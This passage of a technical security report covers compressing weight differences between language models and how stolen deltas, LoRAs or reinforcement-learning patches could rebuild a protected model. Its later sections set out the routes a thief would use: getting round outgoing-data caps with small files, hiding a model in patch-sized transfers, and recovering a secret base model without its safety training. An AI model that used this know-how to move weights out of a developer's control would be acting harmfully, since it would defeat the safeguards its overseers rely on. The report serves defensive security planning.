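Storing a rough value for every weight preserved much more than storing precise values for 128 directions in the same amount of space. Methods that keep only the top singular vectors may therefore lose most of a full fine-tune's effect. This concern applies less to LoRAs trained from the start, because their training can work around the limit on rank.

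In practice, BitDelta shrinks the file by a little less than a factor of 16 because it leaves the input and output vocabulary matrices uncompressed. Liu and colleagues report that the file for Llama 2 70B shrinks from 138 gigabytes to 9, and the file for Llama 2 7B from 13.5 gigabytes to 1.2. A developer can apply the method again to the remaining error. Each additional pass adds another bit per weight and brings the results closer to the original.

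Average scores can hide the loss of a particular behaviour. Later research found that one-bit deltas can weaken the effects of harmful fine-tuning. A company that hosts its customers' fine-tunes may welcome this, but an auditor who tested only the compressed version could underestimate how dangerous the uncompressed model is. An audit should therefore use the exact weights, even if the developer normally stores or serves the one-bit version.

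### Comparing the models bit by bit

Wang and colleagues take a different approach, one that recovers the fine-tune exactly. A BF16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale) and seven for the fraction. The program lines up each weight in the base model with the same weight in the fine-tune and writes a 1 wherever their bits differ:

```
                      sign   exponent   fraction
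base model   1.0000     0    01111111    0000000
fine-tune    1.0078     0    01111111    0000001
difference              0    00000000    0000001
```

This operation is called XOR. When two models are closely related, the result is mostly zeros, and an ordinary compression program shortens long runs of zeros very well. Applying XOR to the difference and the base model restores every bit of the fine-tune.

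Wang and colleagues found that the weights of models in the same family differ mostly in the lower bits of the fraction and almost never in sign. But a long fine-tune can change those lower bits in nearly every weight and leave little pattern to compress, which limits how much space compression can save.

Their XOR method cut the size of many models by more than half. The full system, which also removes duplicate files and matrices, reduced the whole sample by 49.5%. The final version of the paper, *ZipLLM* (2026), reports 54%. Removing duplicate files and compressing without the base models saved 34.6%. Using the base model helps, but an exact delta for an ordinary fine-tune may still be about half the size of the model.

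### Why one step of reinforcement learning changes so few weights

Exact deltas can be far smaller when the two checkpoints are only one training step apart. Developers of reinforcement learning systems need these small deltas because they often train the model on one group of machines and generate the answers it learns from on another. They have to send updated weights to the second group after every step or every few steps.

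Training normally keeps two copies of each weight. The optimiser, the program that applies updates, works on a copy in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps than BF16. The model runs on a copy rounded to BF16. Suppose a weight is 1 and each update adds 0.001. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so the BF16 copy stays at 1 until the FP32 copy passes the halfway point, about 1.0039, which takes four updates.

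| Update | FP32 copy | BF16 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.002 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.003 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.004 | 1.0078 |

The FP32 copy changes with every update, but the copy that the model runs on changes only at the fourth. The FP32 copy keeps the running total, so no update is lost.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows that this rounding explains most of the effect in real models. An update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its BF16 value. The Adam optimiser, which most developers use, typically makes updates about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, so at the paper's learning rate of 0.000003, it would take around 13 updates in the same direction to change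 the BF16 value.

In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, between 94.8% and 97.6% of weights were large enough that BF16 would normally hide a single update. The measured share of unchanged weights was even higher, at about 99% per step, partly because updates in opposite directions cancel out. It stayed above 98% at each of 400 steps. The gradients were almost never zero, so the training signal reached nearly every weight.

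Rounding hides most weight changes only when the learning rate is low. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, reinforcement learning became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, so developers have a reason to keep the rate low. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher rates, so rounding should hide a smaller share of its updates.

The number format matters too. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same kind of update in four formats on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters:

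| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.5% |
| FP16, which has a longer fraction than BF16 | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.6% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 0.07% |

Hu and colleagues also draw on a theory by Zhu et al. (2025), which proposes two causes besides rounding. The reinforcement learning objective keeps the updated model close to the previous one, and the structure of the pretrained weights pushes changes away from the weights' dominant directions. Regardless of the cause, the table does not support the idea that reinforcement learning leaves 99% of the model unchanged in full precision.

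### Sending only the changed weights

PULSE, built by Miahi and Belilovsky, compares the BF16 weights before and after a step. It lists the positions and new values of the weights that changed, then compresses the list. It records each position as the gap from the previous one, because small gaps take fewer bits than large position numbers. The receiving machine writes the new values over the old ones.

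Sending new values instead of arithmetic differences keeps the copies identical, because adding a long series of differences could introduce small rounding errors that accumulate.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced each transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. In live training runs over the public internet, transfers averaged 108 megabytes, about 1/130 the size of the full weights. Every transfer passed a check that the received weights were bit-for-bit correct.

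Hu and colleagues tested much larger models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters. If a share ρ of the model's N weights changes, a simple list needs four bytes for each position and two for each value:

size = ρN × (4 + 2) bytes

The full weights take 2N bytes, which is 1/(3ρ) times the size of the list. With 0.62% of weights changed, the list is about 54 times smaller than the model. Recording the gaps between positions usually cuts each position to two bytes, and compressing the values can cut them to about 1.2 bytes on average. Each changed weight then takes about 3.2 bytes, which makes the list about 100 times smaller than the model. Across the four models tested, the list was 32 to 54 times smaller before these two steps and 60 to 101 times smaller after them.

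This result held for several reinforcement learning algorithms and for training on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The changes were thinly spread through almost the whole network. Only 5% to 6% of the weight matrices and other parameter arrays had no changes at a given update, so a program can't save much by skipping those. Nearly all LoRA weights, by contrast, changed at each update, so Hu and colleagues send the whole LoRA, which is already small.

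A later system had a smaller saving. *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 2% of BF16 weights changed between versions of two Qwen models. For the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, the compressed files took up 2.5 to 2.9 gigabytes, on average 16.3 times less than a full checkpoint. The ratio is this low partly because the paper gives the full checkpoint's size as about 44.5 gigabytes, while 30 billion BF16 weights would take up 60. Some systems can therefore reach a factor of 100, but it isn't safe to assume that all of them will.

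Peng and colleagues also avoid keeping a copy of the old weights. Their program calculates them from the optimiser's saved state, which contains enough information to reverse the latest step. Hardware rounding may prevent it from recovering the old FP32 weights exactly. Because the step can be reversed, anyone who has a checkpoint and its optimiser state can calculate a good approximation of the last step's delta, even if the developer deleted the previous checkpoint.

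At least one commercial developer, the software company Cursor, appears to use small deltas at scale. Hu and colleagues list its coding model, Composer 2, as trained with sparse synchronisation on about a terabyte of weights. They say Cursor's report describes computing clusters in several places that rebuild the current weights from a shared chain of deltas in cloud storage, but doesn't fully explain how Cursor encodes the changes. This supports the claim that Cursor sends deltas, but doesn't establish how small they are.

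### From one step to a whole training run

The 99% figure for unchanged weights doesn't apply to a comparison across a whole stage of training, because changes that rounding hides at one step build up and appear later.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of weights were still the same after eight steps. They also cite Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning changed 5% to 30% of parameters between widely spaced checkpoints. The total grows slowly because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. If each step had permanently changed a different 1% of the weights, every weight would have changed after 100 steps. In Hu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model, about half of the positions changed at the first repeat update had already changed before, rising to about three quarters by the tenth.

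This makes one combined delta much smaller than a record of every step. For PULSE's 7-billion-parameter model, 400 transfers of 140 megabytes total 56 gigabytes, which is four times the size of the model. A single delta from the first step to the last needs only one value for each weight that ended up different.

Even so, the combined delta can be large. At six bytes per changed weight, listing the changes stops saving space once a third of the weights have changed. A run that changed 30% of the weights would be close to that limit, but a more compact list, at 3.2 bytes per changed weight, would make its delta about half the size of the model.

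The full-precision delta is even denser, because almost every FP32 weight changes at almost every step. Developers who keep the FP32 copy therefore can't use this kind of sparsity to store it, and an uncompressed FP32 delta takes up twice as much space as the BF16 model. Analysts need the FP32 delta to resume training or to study changes too small to have reached BF16, but not to study how the model behaves when it runs in BF16.

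A delta with few changed entries can also be hard to approximate with a few singular vectors. In the toy layer, changing only the top-left and bottom-right weights would leave half the matrix untouched but require two singular vectors instead of one. When 1% of the entries in a 4,096-square matrix change at scattered positions, each row has about 41 changes, and usually no small set of directions captures them all. A list of the changed entries compresses well, but a method that keeps only the top 20 singular vectors may miss most of the change.

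### Sizes for a 671-billion-parameter model

The table applies these methods to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1. The methods that list or XOR the changes reproduce the fine-tune's BF16 weights exactly. BitDelta is an approximation and loses some of the fine-tune's behaviour. A saved LoRA records exactly what its training produced, but a low-rank version of somebody else's full delta is only approximate.

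| File | Arithmetic | Size | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights or uncompressed delta | 671 billion × 2 bytes | 1,342 GB | Yes |
| Combined delta for a reinforcement learning run | 671 billion × 5% to 30% × 3.2 bytes | 107 to 644 GB | Yes, in BF16 |
| One-bit delta | 671 billion × 1 bit ÷ 8 | 84 GB | No |
| One reinforcement learning step, simple list | 671 billion × 0.77% × 6 bytes | 31 GB | Yes, in BF16 |
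| The same step, compressed | 671 billion × 0.77% × 3.2 bytes | 17 GB | Yes, in BF16 |
| Rank-16 LoRA | 671 billion × 0.78% × 2 bytes | 10.5 GB | Yes, if training used LoRA |

The 0.77% for a single step comes from Hu and colleagues' work on the 671-billion-parameter model. The share fell to 0.5% or less after the first few steps, which would reduce the compressed file to about 11 gigabytes. The range for a whole run is much less certain because the 5% to 30% comes from experiments on other models. The row for the one-bit delta leaves out the α values, which take up very little space, and is calculated as if the method compresses every matrix.

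The LoRA row assumes that all the model's parameters are in 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. DeepSeek-V3.1's matrices have other shapes, so the true share would differ, and a developer could choose to adapt only some of them. Rank has a bigger effect. Under the same assumption, a rank-1 LoRA would take up about 0.66 gigabytes.

A daily transfer limit gives less protection to smaller files. At one gigabyte a day, copying the full weights would take 3.7 years. Copying the one-bit delta would take 12 weeks, the rank-16 LoRA 11 days, and the rank-1 LoRA less than a day.

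## What can someone do with a stolen weight difference, and how can it be guarded?

A stolen weight difference is useful mainly to someone who has something to combine it with, usually the base model. Adding the difference to the base model gives the thief the finished model, but without the base model the file may be worthless.

### What the thief already has

If the base model is public, a thief who steals the delta can download the base, add the delta and run the fine-tuned model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. For a company that fine-tunes an open model, everything worth protecting is therefore in the delta, even if the delta is only a 52-megabyte adapter.

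A thief who doesn't have the secret base can't run the delta as a model. The toy layer's delta turns the input (3, 1) into (0.5, 1), but this is only a correction to the base's output, which the thief can't compute. The problem is worse for the thief in a real network, because each layer's delta acts on activations that only the complete model produces.

A developer might also publish a fine-tuned model and keep its base model secret. Anyone who stole the weight difference could subtract it from the published weights to recover the base model from before safety training. The thief may not gain much, since fine-tuning can often remove refusals from a public model anyway, but the developer would lose control of a model it had chosen not to release.

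### Updating an older copy

A thief may also hold an old copy of a secret model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. An old copy normally loses value as the developer keeps training, but the thief can use later deltas to bring it up to date.

The sparse patches that reinforcement learning systems send are especially useful to a thief because they contain the new weights, not the differences. Suppose one training step raises the toy layer's top-left weight from 2 to 2.05 and the next raises it to 2.1. A thief who has the original weights and steals only the second patch gets the correct value of 2.1. If the patch contained the difference, 0.05, the thief would get 2.05.

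A thief who misses some patches has wrong values only for the weights that changed in a missed patch and did not change again in a later patch the thief stole. The same weights tend to change repeatedly, so a few late patches can correct much of what the thief missed.

Someone who steals every patch but has no old copy of the model does not have the whole model. If reinforcement learning changes 5% to 30% of the weights over a run, most of the other weights never appear in any patch. The patches still disclose more than differences would, because they contain exact weights from the secret model. Their labels and position numbers can also reveal the names and approximate sizes of the model's matrices, which are part of its architecture.

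Some training systems do send differences. Miahi and Belilovsky also built a version for training one model on several groups of machines at once. After a few local steps, each group sends the others part of its accumulated change in FP32. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each message is 1.77 gigabytes, compared with 30.5 without their method. The new weights depend on the average of all the groups' changes and on momentum from earlier rounds, so a thief with an old copy of the weights couldn't use one intercepted message to update it exactly.

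### Adding the delta to a related model

A thief who doesn't have the right base might have a similar one. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested whether a delta still works on a different version of its base model. They wanted to save developers from repeating fine-tuning for each new base, but their results also show what a thief could do with a similar base.

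They took the delta between Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version and added it to the older Llama 3.0 8B, without any further training:

| Test | Llama 3.0 base | Llama 3.0 base plus the 3.1 delta | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.6 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17.3 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 34.5 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
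| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.7 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 22.3 | 25.9 | 31.3 |

The combined model came within about six points of the real fine-tune on every test. On MATH, it recovered 83% of the newer fine-tune's improvement over the older base. So someone who had only the previous version of a base model could get most of the benefit of the latest fine-tuning.

In the other direction, adding the older delta to Llama 3.1 raised its instruction-following score from 36.4 to 83.3, above the official fine-tune's 80.5. Its MATH score rose only to 29.9, close to the older fine-tune's 28.8, so a newer base doesn't make up for mathematical skill that the older fine-tuning didn't provide.

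Lin and colleagues also tested narrower deltas by training Llama 3.0 8B Instruct separately on three languages. Adding the Turkish delta to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2, the same score as the Llama 3.0 model trained on Turkish. The Sinhala delta didn't help, because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than Llama 3.0 was after training on it.

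To find out when transfer fails, they took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, and exchanged the deltas. The first three checkpoints came from general training on web text. The last two came from a later stage with more scientific and technical material. These are the GSM8K scores for the last checkpoint with each delta:

| Delta added to the last checkpoint | Score |
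|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| From the first checkpoint | 19.6 |
| From the second | 17.3 |
| From the third | 70.3 |
| From the fourth | 77.1 |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5 |

The delta from the fourth checkpoint worked slightly better than the last checkpoint's own fine-tuning, but the deltas from the first two checkpoints ruined the model. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when a straight line between the two models' weights passes only through models that perform well. The target model also has to be capable enough to benefit. The first checkpoint scored 13.2 on its own, 11.9 with the last checkpoint's delta, and 45.1 after its own fine-tuning.

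If a stolen delta is a poor match for the model it is added to, a thief can repair the match with more training. The last checkpoint scored 78.6 after the first checkpoint's delta was added and the result was fine-tuned further. Ordinary fine-tuning without the delta reached 75.5, so the stolen delta would have added only about three points.

All of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each transfer was between models in the same family. Weights in unrelated models don't correspond, so transfer is mainly a concern when a secret base descends from a public one, or when an earlier version of the developer's own base has leaked.

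### What a delta discloses without being run

A delta can also reveal something about its training data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) trained 36 LoRAs on a small Qwen model, using 18 datasets from medicine, programming, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. It then tested whether a classifier could identify a LoRA's subject from 48 numbers summarising the size and spread of its weights. The test LoRAs came from datasets not used to train the classifier.

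It was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The result could be chance, because there were so few datasets that the more cautious 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%. The model's activations (61%) and ordinary text outputs (64%) revealed the subject more reliably. Rane thinks the weight result was weaker mainly because the 48 numbers leave out the directions of the singular vectors.

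The classifier did much better when it had already seen another LoRA trained on the same dataset. In that case, it always identified which of the 18 datasets a LoRA was trained on, even when the two LoRAs had trained on largely different examples from that dataset. A rival who suspects that a company used a particular dataset could therefore check whether it did.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the directions. Many pairs of thin matrices give the same delta. In the toy layer, for example, the column (1, 2) times the row (0.1, 0.2) gives the same result as (2, 4) times (0.05, 0.1). The program therefore first converts every LoRA to a standard form based on singular value decomposition, so a developer can't hide a LoRA's content by rewriting its thin matrices.

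A trained network used this form to predict facial features in each LoRA's training images with an AUROC of 90%, where guessing would score 50%. Its AUROC was 74% for the features of birds but only 61% for the emotions in text. It also predicted LoRAs' scores on a set of science questions with an average error of about 0.3 percentage points. Someone with a large collection of stolen LoRAs could use this kind of method to find the best ones without running any of them.

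Neither method runs the base model when examining a LoRA, but both were trained on labelled LoRAs for the same base model. A thief who stole one LoRA for a secret model would not have such a collection and could not make one without the base model. These leaks are therefore a bigger concern for adapters built on public models.

Other work estimates the amount and mixture of training data. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) predicts how many images were used to train a LoRA for an image generator, with an average error of 0.36 images. *WARP* (2026) estimates what share of the training data came from each subject. One of its methods had an average error of about 12 percentage points on GPT-2-Small. GPT-2-Small is tiny by current standards, and an image LoRA may train on only a few images, so neither result is strong evidence about the post-training of a large language model.

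A thief who also has the base model can learn more. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the weights of a base model and its fine-tune to select texts from a large public collection that are similar to the fine-tune's training data. A news classifier trained on the selected texts was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for random texts and 88% for the benchmark they hoped to match. The method finds substitutes for the training data, which may be enough for a rival to imitate the fine-tune.

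Fine-tuning on private records also raises the concern that an outsider could tell whether a particular record was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tests such attacks on language models fine-tuned with LoRA. Weight decay, a common way to limit overfitting, made almost no difference to the attacks. A thief who has the base model could also try Goel and colleagues' method, which makes a model describe its own weight difference in words.

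### Recovering a secret base from several fine-tunes

In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered a base model's original weights from several models fine-tuned from it with different LoRAs. Each model contained the original weights plus a small change of its own, and their program separated the shared weights from the changes.

The method recovered the original weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, almost perfectly from five fine-tunes. For Mistral 7B, a language model, it used 12 fine-tunes from supervised training or eight from training on human preferences. The recovered Mistral model's answers were very similar to the original's, so the method in effect undid the safety training.

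Horwitz and colleagues worked with complete models into which the developer had already merged the LoRAs. Their result doesn't show that several stolen LoRA files would reveal a secret base, because a separate LoRA file doesn't contain the base weights. The method threatens a developer that keeps its base secret but releases several merged versions, perhaps for different customers. The researchers knew of no defence, and they didn't extend the method to full fine-tuning, which they expect to be the hardest case.

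### How sensitive is a delta?

One can reasonably argue for lighter controls on a delta whose base is secret. The delta doesn't run without the base, it reveals a limited amount about its training data, and strict controls take time. A team that trains thousands of small LoRAs to develop a diffing method can't guard each one as strictly as a frontier model. Security staff also have limited time, and they may use it better by guarding the base.

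The argument for guarding deltas like the full weights is that a developer can't know what a thief already has. The thief may have stolen an earlier checkpoint without anyone noticing, or may be working with someone who did. A thief who can't use the delta yet can keep it and reconstruct the complete model if the base leaks or the developer publishes it, even years later.

The second argument is stronger for deltas that contain valuable capabilities or remove safety training. A stolen LoRA that only makes a model mention basketball would do little harm. A sensible rule would give a delta the same protection as the model it produces when combined with its base. Developers could relax that rule for deltas that add nothing valuable or dangerous, but not just because the file is small or doesn't run by itself.

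### What a one-year cap lets through

Suppose a developer wants the theft of a 1.34-terabyte model to take at least a year. This allows about 3.7 gigabytes of outgoing data a day. At that rate, the compressed deltas from the previous section would take far less time:

| File | Size | Time to copy | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1,342 GB | 1 year | The architecture and computing power |
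| Combined delta for a reinforcement learning run | 107 to 644 GB | 29 to 175 days | The checkpoint from before the run |
| One-step patch at a sixteenth of the model's size | 82 GB | 22 days | The previous step's checkpoint |
| One-step patch at a hundredth of the model's size | 13 GB | Under 4 days | The previous step's checkpoint |
| Rank-16 LoRA | 10.5 GB | 3 days | The base model |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 0.66 GB | About 4 hours | The base model |

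The two patch sizes use the compression ratios that Peng and colleagues and Miahi and Belilovsky reached on much smaller models.

The rank-16 LoRA in the table is more worrying than the patch, even though it is smaller, because it can contain everything the model learned in a fine-tuning run. The patch contains the result of a single training step, which is of little use to a thief who already has the previous step's weights.

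Lowering the cap soon becomes impractical. For the rank-16 LoRA to take a year to steal, the cap would have to be 29 megabytes a day. For a 52-megabyte adapter, it would have to be about 140 kilobytes a day, which is smaller than one of the crosscoder reports described earlier.

The cap also conflicts with reinforcement learning. Four hundred patches of 13 gigabytes each total 5.2 terabytes, which would take almost four years to send at 3.7 gigabytes a day. If the machines that generate answers are outside the protected network, the developer has to exempt this traffic from the cap. A compromised program could then hide the full model in about 100 files, each the size of an ordinary patch. Keeping those machines inside the protected network makes the exemption unnecessary.

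### Making, storing and sending deltas

Diffing produces many deltas that nobody needs to keep, because a later job can recompute them from the same checkpoints. A job can subtract two checkpoints on the protected server, analyse the delta and then delete it. This leaves fewer small files for a thief to find, although anyone who can read both checkpoints can still recreate the delta.

A developer can't delete an adapter that customers use, but it could merge the adapter into the base and delete the separate file. A thief would then have to take 1.3 terabytes instead of 10 gigabytes, which an ordinary cap on outgoing data protects well. But a service that runs many customers' adapters on one shared base needs them as separate files. Horwitz and colleagues also recovered a base model from several merged models, and a thief could do the same, so each merged model needs the same protection as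 the base.

Storing adapters and base models on different systems, with different encryption keys, helps only if the base is secret. A thief who breaks into the adapter store then can't run the fine-tuned model, because the base is missing. The protection is much weaker if one administrator holds both sets of keys, and it doesn't cover the servers that run the fine-tuned model, because they need both parts.

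Patches need protection in transit because reinforcement learning systems often send them between sites. In live runs by Miahi and Belilovsky, a network of relay machines distributed patches over the public internet. Peng and colleagues' system can put patches in shared storage, where machines in other clusters collect them. If only the sending and receiving machines hold the encryption keys, a thief who controls the relay or the storage can't read the patches.

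Encryption in transit doesn't help if a thief controls a receiving machine, which may hold the complete current model. Patches also need digital signatures, because someone who could replace one could change the model's behaviour. The checksums used in the live runs confirm that the weights arrived intact, but they don't hide a patch's contents. An attacker who can replace both the patch and its checksum can also defeat the check.

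The developer should delete each patch from shared storage once every receiver has applied it. A machine that joins later can get a full checkpoint through a more tightly controlled channel.

Limits on content can stop files that are too small for a volume cap to catch. The server can release only approved types of result, such as labels and grades, and refuse adapters, patches and other weight arrays of any size. Scanning files for numbers that look like weights would be less reliable, because a thief can encrypt or disguise the weights. The allowed formats must also be narrow, since a free-text field can carry a small adapter in pieces.

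### Adapters in inventories and security standards

A developer needs a list of its deltas before it can apply any of these rules. One reinforcement learning run can produce hundreds of patches, and Diff Interpretation Tuning used 4,760 LoRAs. Software should add each file to the list automatically and record its base model's hash, the training that produced it, who can read it and its deletion date. If a base model later leaks, the developer can find every delta that has become usable.

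The main security standards offer only partial guidance on these files. RAND defines model weights as the parameters a model learns in training, which, read literally, includes an adapter and every intermediate checkpoint. But RAND also assumes that a model's size helps protect it, which is true of a full checkpoint but not of an adapter or a patch.

The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes a hardware cap on output that relies on size in the same way, but it calls for other controls where the cap doesn't work. Its first revision focuses on requirements that developers must plan for years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. Anthropic's published limits on outgoing bandwidth are also meant to stop the theft of a model's full weights.

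Under SL5, the developer decides which models need the highest protection, based on their capabilities. An adapter has no capabilities by itself, so a developer that assesses each file separately could give it too little protection. The developer can avoid this by extending each model's protection to its adapters, patches and intermediate checkpoints.
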